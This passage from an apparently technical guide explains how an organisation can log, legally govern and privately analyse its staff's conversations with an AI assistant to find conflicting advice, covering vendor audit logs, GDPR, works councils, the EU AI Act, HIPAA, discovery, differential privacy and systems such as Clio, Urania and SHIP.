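The table lists the records an auditor needs in order to compare two answers and later explain why they differ.

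| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Question, as typed | Which material facts the user stated |
| Answer, in full | What the assistant recommended, and on what conditions |
| Earlier turns | Facts and identity cues from earlier in the conversation |
| Documents retrieved, with version and passages | Whether both answers drew on the same text |
| User's permissions at the time | Whether the search could have reached a document that it did not return |
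| Model, version and mode | Whether both users got the same model with the same settings |
| Instructions in force | Whether someone edited them between the two answers |
| Memory supplied to the model | Whether details from old conversations affected the answer |
| Date and time | Which policy applied, and what changed between the two answers |

An auditor can usually find a conflict from the question, answer, earlier turns and time. The other records help the auditor find its cause, because replaying a question requires recreating the original conditions.

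The log needs to show which version of a file the assistant read, not just the file's name. If it shows only that the assistant read "Leave policy.docx" and someone has edited the file since, the auditor can't know what text the logistics manager's answer came from. The assistant's instructions can change too, so the organization should keep every version of them with the dates it was in use. The log also needs a code for each user, which need not reveal a name, so that the auditor can distinguish two people who got different answers from one person who asked twice.

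### What three products record

The audit log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, shows who used Copilot, when and in which application. According to Microsoft, it also identifies the files and emails that Copilot accessed, the model's name and version, and the version of any agent (a customized assistant). The log holds only message identifiers for the prompt and response, not their text. Microsoft stores the text in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search with eDiscovery tools, software for finding evidence in legal cases. An auditor therefore has to match the log entries to the stored text.

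The audit log identifies the file Copilot used but not the passage. Microsoft explains that an organization can preserve the version of each file that Copilot refers to, but only if it first sets up a retention label for this purpose. Another field in the log shows whether Copilot searched the public web. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft also logs changes to their components and settings, which can help date a change in the instructions.

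Anthropic's equivalent is an interface that lets a customer's software fetch records. For customers on the Enterprise plan, it returns the full text of each chat, along with the user, the times, any attached files and the name of the model, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. The model's name is recorded once per chat, not for each message, so the record may not show that a user switched models partway through. Staff can also work in projects, which are workspaces with their own instructions and documents. Anthropic's *Projects* shows that a project's record includes its instructions and the time of its last update. The record holds only one set of instructions, so an auditor who wants earlier versions should save a copy regularly.

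Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* lists what the interface leaves out. Transcripts of sessions on a user's own computer omit the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. More importantly, the interface does not return prompts or answers from assistants that customers build on Anthropic's developer platform. A company with such an assistant has to keep its own log, which takes more work but lets the company record every item in the table.

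OpenAI offers a similar service for ChatGPT Enterprise and its education plan. It introduced a new log of conversations on March 5, 2026 and removed the old way of fetching them on June 5, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. An organization that missed the change may have a gap in its records from June 5 onward. According to Elastic, whose software collects such logs, the new log includes each message's text, the model, the tools used, any web addresses cited and the identifier of the previous message, which an auditor can use to rebuild the conversation. A separate log covers requests to connected apps and the results they returned, which may show what the assistant retrieved. For custom agents, a third log can include the instructions and each access to memory.

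None of these lists includes everything a user was allowed to open at the time. An organization can fill this gap by saving a dated copy of its permission groups whenever they change.

### How long records last and what they miss

The suppliers keep records for very different periods. Microsoft sells licenses that extend how long it keeps audit records, while Anthropic lets Enterprise customers choose how long their chats are kept, with a minimum of 30 days.

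| Product | Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Audit record without text | 180 days by default, up to 10 years with extra licenses |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts and responses | Depends on the organization's retention policy |
| Claude Enterprise | Activity feed without chat text | 6 years |
| Claude Enterprise | Chat text | The organization's chosen period, unless the user deletes the chat sooner |
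| ChatGPT Enterprise | Compliance logs, including message text | 30 days |

Suppose the logistics employee learns in July that a colleague carried over leave in December. OpenAI's log of the conversation expired months ago, so the company has a copy only if it downloaded one. Copilot's default record of the files has expired too. The company may still have a Claude chat, but only if its own retention period is long enough. The interface also has no record of Claude activity from before the company switched it on.

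Users can also delete conversations. Anthropic's interface still lists a deleted Claude chat but doesn't return its text. Microsoft's retention policies can preserve a deleted Copilot message until the retention period ends. If staff tend to delete conversations about illness or grievances, a log that doesn't preserve deleted messages will contain too few of them, and the audit will miss conflicting advice on those subjects.

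A log can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. In August 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, disclosed that Copilot could use a file's contents without the audit log recording which file. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that the fault could arise by chance and that Korman disclosed it after Microsoft said it would not inform customers. Microsoft had fixed the fault before the disclosure, and Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test in which the log listed the files correctly. In records from before the fix, a missing file name does not prove that Copilot answered without using a file.

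Configuration can cause similar gaps. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot activity silently disappears from an organization's monitoring if nobody has subscribed to a particular feed. Microsoft also excludes some channels from its logging of Copilot Studio agents. An auditor can check for such gaps by asking the assistant a question that only one known document answers, then looking for that document in the log.

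### Purpose, lawful basis and impact assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers these logs because they contain information about identifiable people. These people include the employee on probation, whose name and start date a manager may type into the assistant.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires an organization to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. If the company told staff that it keeps conversations for security investigations, comparing the advice in them is a new purpose. The company then has to weigh the factors in Article 6(4), such as the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for staff. It must also tell staff before the comparison starts. It is simpler to name advice audits as a purpose when the assistant launches, and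 to state how the conversations will not be used, such as in performance reviews.

The organization also needs a lawful basis. Consent is rarely suitable because employees may feel unable to refuse, as European regulators point out in their guidelines on consent. A private employer is more likely to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires that the employer have a genuine interest, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the rights of the people concerned not outweigh it. Treating employees consistently is a good reason for an audit, but necessity is harder to show. If planted questions would reveal the same conflict, the employer has little justification for reading real conversations about it, which is another reason to run the planted questions first.

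Legitimate interests alone are not enough to process data about health, trade union membership, religion and other special categories, which also requires an exception under Article 9. One exception covers processing necessary to meet obligations in employment law, but it probably does not cover a general check on the quality of advice. Staff questions often include special category data, since anyone who asks about sick pay may describe an illness. Unless its lawyers identify an exception that applies, the company should exclude these conversations from the audit and test the same subjects with planted questions.

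Before starting, the company will probably have to write a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires one for processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Under European guidelines, processing that shows two of nine warning signs usually needs an assessment. An audit of staff conversations can easily show three, because it may involve systematic monitoring, sensitive data and people in a weak position to object. The assessment must describe the processing, justify its necessity and proportionality, and set out the risks and safeguards. The safeguards can include the technical methods of hiding identities described in the next section.

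The United Kingdom has kept its own version of the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforced it at the time, published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023. Under it, employers should tell workers what they monitor and why, use the least intrusive means that will work, and normally seek workers' views when assessing the impact. The guidance allows covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime. An audit of leave advice would not qualify, so the employer would have to tell staff about it.

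Workers can also ask for the personal data that monitoring has produced about them. The logistics employee might obtain parts of the manager's conversation this way without going to court, although the company would also have to consider the manager's privacy.

### Works councils in Germany

Many companies in Germany have a works council, which employees elect to represent them. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

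In 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their private accounts. The court found no right of co-determination over monitoring, because the employer had no access to the data in those accounts. By contrast, a company whose assistant keeps a log linking each question to a named employee would need the works council's agreement before introducing the logging, and should negotiate the audit at the same time. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

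The agreement can settle who sees names, how long the company keeps conversations and whether it may use them for discipline, but it can't lower the standard of data protection. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *K GmbH* that such agreements must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including those on necessity and sensitive data. The employer in that case had tested new personnel software with real employee records and transferred more kinds of data than its works agreement allowed. The Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee €200, which is a small sum for one person, but an audit may cover thousands.

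### The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs

Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems, the organizations that use them in their work, to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This applies only to logs under the deployer's control.

This duty does not yet apply to workplace systems. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most of the rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III to December 2, 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are largely cosmetic and mainly buy time.

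Whether a staff assistant is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Annex III lists systems for recruitment, for decisions that affect the terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance or behavior. An assistant meant to recommend which employees to dismiss probably falls within these categories. One that explains the leave policy to anyone who asks probably doesn't, because a manager makes the decision, but this is less clear if managers routinely follow its answers when they approve or refuse requests. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, but not if they profile people.

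Mills notes that a deployer who repurposes a supplier's system for a high-risk use takes on the much heavier duties of a provider. A personnel office that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking disciplinary cases could take on those duties without realizing it. The audit software could also become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate the staff who asked the questions, so it should compare answers and not rate the users.

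Where the duty applies, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works. It does not generally require the full text of each answer, so a log that complies may still not be useful for the audit. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for a conflict discovered at the end of the leave year. The organization should therefore decide what to keep based on what the audit needs and data protection law permits, and treat the Act as a minimum where it applies.

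### Health records and clinical assistants

Doctors' questions to an assistant usually contain patient information. In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets a hospital use it for "health care operations" without each patient's authorization. These operations include quality assessment and improvement, so a hospital can compare the advice two of its doctors received. The hospital must limit the information to the minimum necessary, which for most comparisons means the clinical facts without the patient's name. It also needs a contract with any supplier that handles the records on its behalf.

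An audit counts as research under HIPAA if its main aim is to produce knowledge for general use, such as a published estimate of how often clinical assistants contradict themselves. The hospital would then normally need patients' authorization or a waiver from a review board, unless it first removed the identifying details.

A doctor's conversation with an assistant may be part of the patient's record. HIPAA gives patients access to records that a provider uses to make decisions about them, and a conversation that a doctor used to set a drug dose might qualify. The hospital should decide this before it sets a deletion period, because state laws often require it to keep medical records for years. Supplier settings can conflict with such a requirement. For sessions on users' own computers, Anthropic normally keeps transcripts for six years, but for only 30 days in organizations that have enabled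 its HIPAA settings.

In the EU, Article 9 of the GDPR allows the use of health data that is necessary to provide care or manage health services, if people bound by professional secrecy handle it. This gives a hospital a stronger legal basis for an audit than an employer has for auditing questions about sick pay. In England, doctors also owe patients a duty of confidence. The team that treated a patient can normally rely on implied consent to audit its own care. Outside reviewers generally need anonymized records, the patient's explicit consent or special approval under the National Health Service Act 2006.

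### Whether staff will stop asking

The law requires the organization to tell staff about the audit, and the announcement may change what they ask the assistant. An employee who wants to know how to report a manager, or how much leave to expect during an undisclosed pregnancy, may not ask if other people might read the conversation.

No published study appears to measure this effect for a workplace assistant, but research in other settings makes it plausible. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from a virtual interviewer. Those who believed software was running it were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who believed a person was controlling it. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 revelations about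 US government surveillance. People may have worried about how reading these articles would look, even though there was nothing wrong with doing so.

People's attitudes to employers suggest the same. In a survey that the UK Information Commissioner's Office published with its guidance, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. The survey does not show how many would stop asking questions, and many staff may already assume that the company can read what they type. A notice that limits who reads the conversations could even reassure them.

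An organization can measure whether an audit discourages sensitive questions by starting it in a few departments at a time. Using counts by topic, it can compare how the share of questions about illness, grievances and discipline changes after each announcement with the change over the same period in departments that have not yet joined. It should also count inquiries to the personnel office, since staff who take their sensitive questions there are still getting advice. If staff stop asking these questions in either place, the audit may be doing more harm than the conflicting advice it finds.

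If staff asked fewer sensitive questions, the log would no longer reflect what they want to know, which would also distort the results. Excluding some subjects from review might prevent this, but auditors could then check those subjects only with planted questions. The announcement should name the excluded subjects so that staff know their questions about them won't be reviewed.

### What a court may see

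Courts can order the parties to a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England. Suppose an audit report in March records that managers receive opposite advice about leave during probation, and the company does not correct the assistant until September. An employee who lost leave in June could use the report to argue that the company knew of the problem and let it continue.

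Office 365 IT Pros passes on a warning from the law firm Redgrave that logs of the files Copilot accessed could lead an opponent in a lawsuit to demand those files as well. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it generally must preserve relevant evidence, and US courts can penalize it for failing to do so. In Microsoft's system, a legal hold suspends the permanent deletion of Copilot messages.

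Legal privilege protects only some of an audit's documents from disclosure. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to communications between a company's ordinary employees and its lawyers, but held that it does not protect the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo on whether the company is liable for the lost leave would normally be privileged. The two managers' conversations existed before any lawyer saw them, and sending copies to the legal department does not make them privileged.

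A second US rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared because of expected litigation, so it is a poor fit for a routine audit. After the bank Capital One suffered a data breach, its lawyers oversaw a report by the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway. A company that audits its assistant every quarter to improve advice would probably struggle to claim the protection for the same reason, even if a lawyer signed the instructions.

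England has comparable protections, with a similar limit. Litigation privilege applies only if a party reasonably expects litigation and creates the document mainly for that litigation. In EU competition investigations, communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). US hospitals can also protect certain safety analyses under a 2005 federal law by preparing them for a registered patient safety organization, though the original medical records remain open to disclosure.

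The organization should write the audit report as if an opponent will read it. The report should state what the auditors tested, what they found and how certain they are, without guessing at liability. If a finding raises a legal question, the organization can ask its lawyers separately and keep their advice confidential. Each serious finding should have an owner and a deadline, because a record of prompt correction is the best answer to the charge that the organization knew and did nothing. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later correction to prove that the organization was at fault, although the court may admit it for other purposes.

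Avoiding an audit does not remove the risk, because a claimant who obtains both managers' conversations can compare them too. Some laws protect employers that review their own practices. Under the Massachusetts Equal Pay Act, for example, an employer has a defense against pay discrimination claims if it has reviewed its pay practices in good faith within the previous three years and made reasonable progress on any gaps. There seems to be no similar defense for employers that audit their AI assistants.

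## Analysing staff conversations without exposing the staff

Software can analyse the log of the sales and logistics managers' conversations and give an auditor only general findings, so the auditor doesn't have to read the conversations. AI companies have built systems that do this to study how people use their chatbots. None of these systems checks for conflicting advice, but an organization can borrow parts of them.

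### How Clio summarizes conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

1. Extract attributes. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to omit private details.
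2. Embed. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Cluster. An algorithm groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
4. Drop small clusters. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. Summarize. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
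6. Audit. A model checks the descriptions and removes every cluster that still reveals private information.

The logistics manager's conversation might be summarised as "The user wants to know whether an employee can keep unused leave" and placed in a cluster called "Answer questions about annual leave", and the analyst would see only the cluster.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic transcripts in 15 languages, each belonging to one of 20 categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Reviewers also checked Clio's descriptions of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. The main fault was that descriptions of long conversations on several topics left some topics out. For example, a description of a long exchange about expenses could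 omit a question about leave at the end.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the first step. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes fairly short conversations. At the company with 8,000 staff, 100,000 conversations would be about 12 per person, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

However, a company probably can't get a Clio report on its own staff. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio's insights are never about a specific customer's behavior. The company would have to build its own version, starting from the prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published.

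### Why conflicts drop out

Clio discards small clusters to protect the people in them, so it can miss a conflict that involves only two people. If the minimum is 50 conversations and 30 managers ask about carrying over leave during probation, the topic may vanish from the results or merge with other small clusters. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes studies in which small clusters were merged. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones.

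If 200 managers ask, the cluster is kept, but its title and description cover only what the managers asked, so a reader still can't tell whether they got the same answer.

The auditor could change the questions in the first step, because an attribute can be anything a model can extract from a conversation. One attribute might be whether the assistant said that leave carries over, with the options "yes", "no", "depends" and "not discussed". A cluster with 140 yeses and 60 noes would be worth investigating.

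The "not discussed" option is essential because, as Anthropic warns, a model forced to judge every conversation will do so even when there is little evidence. Anthropic also notes that the published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgments about the assistant's behavior.

An organization would therefore have to test such questions itself, which is difficult if nobody may read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only aggregated results. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and the researchers could not read the conversations to check. Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that the question was badly worded. An organization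 can avoid some of these problems by trying its questions on conversations from its planted tests, which contain nothing private.

Even if the answers are accurate, the 140 yeses and 60 noes may not conflict, because all the noes could have come from a country with a different law. To check, the auditor has to split the cluster by every material fact. The more finely the auditor splits it, the more groups the system will suppress for falling below the minimum size. Four facts with two possible values each would divide the 200 conversations into as many as 16 groups, averaging 12 or 13 conversations, and most groups would be below the minimum.

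### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends partly on models following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues note that formal guarantees are hard to apply to such rich text. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a mathematical guarantee for simpler results such as counts. It limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition, which looks like this with the symbols changed to suit a log of conversations:

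Pr[A(L) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(L′) ∈ E] + δ

- L is the log, and L′ is the same log with one conversation added or removed.
- A is the analysis, which includes some deliberate randomness, and A(L) is its result.
- E is any set of possible results, such as "the published count is above 10".
- ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If it is close to zero, every result is almost as likely without the conversation as with it.
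- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which is zero for the simple count below.

Suppose the assistant told 12 managers that leave lapses, and the company wants to publish that number. *Counting Queries*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, describes how to add random noise to the count first. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 1, the published figure might be 11 or 14. Without one of those managers, say the logistics manager, the true count would be 11. But any published figure is at most e¹, or about 2.72, times as likely with that manager in the log as without, so readers can't tell with confidence whether the manager asked.

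The noise is the same size regardless of the count, so it matters much more for small groups. The table shows the range in which 95% of published figures would fall.

| True count | Published figure, ε = 1 | Published figure, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 5 | −28 to 32 |
| 12 | 9 to 15 | −18 to 42 |
| 400 | 397 to 403 | 370 to 430 |

A count of two is nearly useless by design, even at ε = 1, because a reliable one would expose the people in it.

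Hiding one person's conversation takes more noise in a count of conflicts than in a count of answers. NIST's method assumes that whether a record counts does not depend on other records, but an answer conflicts only with someone else's answer. If 30 managers got a yes and only the logistics manager got a no, there are 30 conflicting pairs, and removing the logistics manager's conversation leaves none. The noise would have to be about 30 times as large to hide that conversation. The company should instead publish the numbers of yeses and noes. If the assistant gave 310 yeses and 90 noes in similar cases, errors of about 3 from the noise would not conceal the split.

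The guarantee weakens with each analysis of the same log because the values of ε add up, so an organization has to set a total and divide it among its reports. Protection for one conversation is also weaker than protection for one person, since a manager may have asked about the same employee in five conversations. A supplier's claim that its product is differentially private therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the value of ε and the unit protected, such as a conversation or a person. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such claims.

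### What private summaries can show

Urania, the system that Liu, Cohen and colleagues developed at Google, follows Clio's outline but adds noise to the cluster centers, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts within each cluster. It drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list. The model that writes the summaries receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations, so it can't repeat a private remark from one of them.

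This protection removes much of the detail. Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a similar system without differential privacy. Urania covered 72.3% of the other system's topics at the loosest privacy setting they tested, and only 7.8% at the strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee. The ε values for the three kinds of noise add up to 4, so a result can be up to 55 times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. At the loosest setting they add up to 16, and the factor is almost nine million. The formal guarantee at that setting is very weak, although these are worst-case limits and the real leakage may be much smaller.

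An auditor could use Urania to choose common subjects for planted questions. Urania would probably miss rare subjects, and the auditor could not tell from keywords such as "leave" and "probation" whether the answers agreed.

Google has since used Urania to answer specific questions about conversations as well. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to create or edit images. The system answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object, and reported the percentage of yes answers in each cluster. A question about whether the assistant gave certain advice could similarly reveal that its advice differed between conversations.

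Tucker-Ray and colleagues' results suit a much larger organization than the company with 8,000 staff. The researchers excluded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations and kept the total ε to 0.04 or less. At an ε of 0.04, a single count would have a margin of error of about ±75, which is trivial among millions of conversations but larger than most groups of similar cases at one company.

Clusters are also a poor basis for quarterly audits. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that records on the same subject can land in different clusters, and that clusters from one analysis may not match those from the next. Razeghi's system, DP-SPIN, measures concepts the analyst names in advance. It can also cap each user's total contribution, so that the privacy guarantee covers each person and not just each conversation.

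After correcting the leave answer, the personnel office could use DP-SPIN to check whether "the assistant said that leave lapses during probation" was becoming less common. It would miss any conflict that nobody had thought to specify. Razeghi tested it on consumer complaints and reviews rather than on advice from an assistant.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026), also from Google, comes closer to what an auditor needs because it keeps track of how attributes relate to each other, such as which kinds of response the assistant gave on which topics. The analyst first supplies questions, and a model works out which attributes are needed to answer them. SHIP then builds categories for each attribute, sorts the conversations into them and publishes a synthetic table, with invented rows that together approximate the patterns in the real log.

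Chen and colleagues had an AI agent answer questions about a collection of conversations using only each system's published results. With ε at 1 and 10,000 synthetic conversations, the agent answered 71.3% of the questions correctly from SHIP's table, 3.3% from Urania's summaries, and 26.0% from the results of the best other system. This collection is closer in size to a company's log than Google's millions of conversations are. The comparison favors SHIP because Urania's developers aimed at open-ended exploration rather than specific questions. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their reference answers use three levels of categories, as SHIP does.

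For the leave question, the table could have columns for country, contract type, probation status and the assistant's answer. If the answer was yes in 70% of the rows for permanent employees on probation in Country A and no in the other 30%, the auditor would have a good reason to test that question.

SHIP would still miss conflicting advice given to only two managers, because it groups rare categories under "other". Every system in the comparison failed on very detailed questions. The table is also built from patterns among a few columns at a time, so a combination of four material facts and an answer is partly an estimate. Two contradictory rows do not by themselves prove that the assistant gave inconsistent advice, since neither row corresponds to a real conversation.

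### How far to trust the safeguards

Tamkin and colleagues audited Clio's output for 5,000 conversations and found no cluster that contained private information. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an outside audit with a more reassuring result. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the cluster descriptions in Anthropic's research pilot, and they identified no one. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

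Annamalai and colleagues do not believe that this audit rules out their attack. They argue that wider access for researchers gives some people, including the researchers' acquaintances, an opportunity and a motive that the audit did not consider. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker more capable than the most practical one. Anthropic had already published a threat model, a description of the attacks it guards against, with the audit results. In it, Anthropic judged this kind of interference possible but too difficult to be worth the effort.

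The audit has two other limits that matter to an employer. The pilot included no data from business customers, and Anthropic assumed an adversary who knows only what a member of the public could find out, while a colleague knows much more.

### Why small workplaces are harder

Removing names does little to protect staff if job, site and topic together identify one person. If the company with 8,000 staff has 40 sites and 25 job titles, there are 1,000 combinations of site and title, with an average of eight people in each. Adding the topic and month of a conversation will often narrow that to one person. "A shift supervisor at the northern depot asked about dismissing someone on sick leave" contains no name, but people at the depot may know who asked and who is ill, even if the sick employee has never used the assistant.

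Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it identifies a 15-person business, and many workplace teams are smaller than that. Narrowing the possibilities to a few people can also do harm. Anthropic points out that the acceptable number depends on the subject, because narrowing a finding to 20 people matters much less if they like swimming than if they are seeking advice on ending a relationship. A site manager who learns that one of six employees asked how to report a manager might treat all six with suspicion.

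Readers can sometimes work out a number that a report omits. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so readers can infer that the one remaining conversation belongs to the omitted high-frustration category. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes someone. In a small workplace it could easily do so, and the organization may have to hide a second category.

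Comparing successive reports can have the same effect. If a site's running total of grievance questions rises by one in a week when only one supervisor was at work, colleagues can guess who asked. Wording is another risk. The specialists at Imperial could trace distinctive phrases only to a widely used public project, but colleagues could identify a team from a project's code name or a machine's nickname.

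The list of material facts shows what the software can leave out of a report. The user's site and job title are normally not on the list for leave, so a report on conflicting leave advice needs neither. Omitting such details will not be enough to protect staff everywhere. A hospice with 60 staff, for example, may have no safe way to report on its log and may do better to rely on planted questions.

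### Access in stages

Finding conflicting advice given to two people requires comparing their conversations, but no person has to see those conversations at the start. An organization can run the comparison in one place, let very little information out, and make each further level of access harder to get.

The comparison runs inside a restricted system that holds the log and can't be browsed by staff. Software there can read complete conversations, and it needs no minimum cluster size because its working results stay inside the system. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong version of such a system. A language model processes the sensitive text in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware shields from outside inspection, and only aggregated and anonymized results leave it.

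Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic's safety investigations search without a minimum size and can link results to individual accounts, so Anthropic restricts the results to a small number of authorized staff. These investigations are a precedent for dropping the minimum size in an audit of advice, but an audit has less reason to identify anyone, because the users have done nothing wrong.

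Only the topic and the type of conflict leave the restricted system, for example "leave during probation: opposite action". The software should choose both from fixed lists, because a description written freely by a model might include a job title or a phrase that identifies someone. Releasing the findings once a month prevents colleagues from connecting a finding to a particular day.

Even this short line shows that at least two people asked about the topic. For some subjects, such as changing one's legal gender at work, that could expose someone. The list should use broader headings for sensitive subjects, and only the auditors should receive the individual findings. If the company wants to publish totals, it can add noise to them as described above.

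The auditor then tries to reproduce the conflict with invented cases. The material facts of the original cases stay inside the system, so the auditor has to try likely combinations of facts. Three countries and two contract types make six versions of the question about leave during probation, or 120 runs if the auditor asks each version 20 times. If both answers appear for the same version, the auditor has confirmed a conflict and can show the evidence to anyone, because the manager and employee in it are invented.

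If the answers all agree, the original conflict may still have been real. One manager's answer may have come from an email that the test account can't open, or someone may have updated the policy since. The comparison software may also have made a mistake. The auditor can try other wordings of the question and have volunteers ask it from their own accounts, which will settle many of these cases.

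If invented cases do not settle a disagreement between answers, the auditor can ask to open the original conversations, and a named person must approve each request. This person should not belong to the audit team or manage the users concerned. A senior privacy officer could do it, together with a member of the works council if there is one. The request should explain why the invented cases were not enough and what could happen if the disagreement stays unresolved. A possible error in a drug dose would justify opening a conversation, but a disagreement about parking permits would not.

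If the request is approved, the auditor should see only the relevant part of each conversation, with names removed, and the system should record who opened it and when. The restricted system still holds the users' codes, so it can alert the people who received the conflicting advice without identifying them to the auditor. The company can also publish the number of requests and approvals each year, so staff can judge how often anyone reads what they type.

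## Finding conflicting answers in the conversation log

The assistant's answers to the sales and logistics managers are both in the company's log, but software has to pick out those two conversations from thousands of unrelated ones. The whole comparison runs inside the restricted system, which releases only topics and types of conflict.

### The procedure

The program needs a month of conversations and the lists of material facts that the organization's specialists have written. It then works through six steps:

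1. Select the advice. A model keeps every conversation in which the assistant told someone what they may, must or should do. It drops translations, summaries and similar tasks unless the text states a rule. For example, a draft email telling an employee that unused leave has lapsed contains advice about leave.
2. Write advice records. An advice record is a structured summary of one answer: the question, the material facts, the recommendation and its conditions. A conversation that covers expenses and then leave produces two records.
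3. Group the records. Records go into the same group if they share a topic and agree on every material fact.
4. Compare answers within each group. The program looks for material conflicts.
5. Score each conflict. The program records the grade of conflict, such as opposite action or missing warning, and the harm that could follow.
6. Send the worst conflicts to a reviewer. The reviewer tries to reproduce them with invented cases.

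The program should rank conflicts by possible harm first and grade second, and send the reviewer one item per group. If 30 managers were told that leave carries over and ten were told that it lapses, the group contains 300 conflicting pairs but probably needs only one investigation.

### Two advice records

These are the records for the two managers' conversations:

| Field | Sales manager | Logistics manager |
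|---|---|---|
| User code | U-2217 | U-5048 |
| Date of the question | December 9 | December 11 |
| Topic | Carrying over leave | Carrying over leave |
| Question | Can someone on probation carry unused leave into the new year? | What happens to leftover holiday if a new starter hasn't passed probation? |
| Employee's country | Country A | Country A |
| Contract type | Permanent | Permanent |
| Probation status | On probation | On probation |
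| Policy that applies | This January's | This January's |
| Recommendation | Leave carries over | Leave lapses on December 31 |
| Limit | Five days | No days |
| Conditions | Manager's approval | None |
| Did the advice change during the conversation? | No | No |

The two questions share few words, but their records have the same topic and the same four material facts, so the program compares them. The records omit the managers' departments, which are not material facts.

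The model that writes the records should copy the sentence that supports each entry, so that another model or an authorized person can check it. Numbers should go in a separate field so that software can compare values such as five days and ten days exactly, without interpreting prose.

### How many pairs there are

A log of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the company's assistant gives one answer in each of 40,000 advice conversations in a month, that month's log contains about 800 million pairs. Sorting the answers into 1,000 groups of 40 and comparing only answers in the same group leaves 780 pairs per group, or 780,000 in total, about a thousandth as many.

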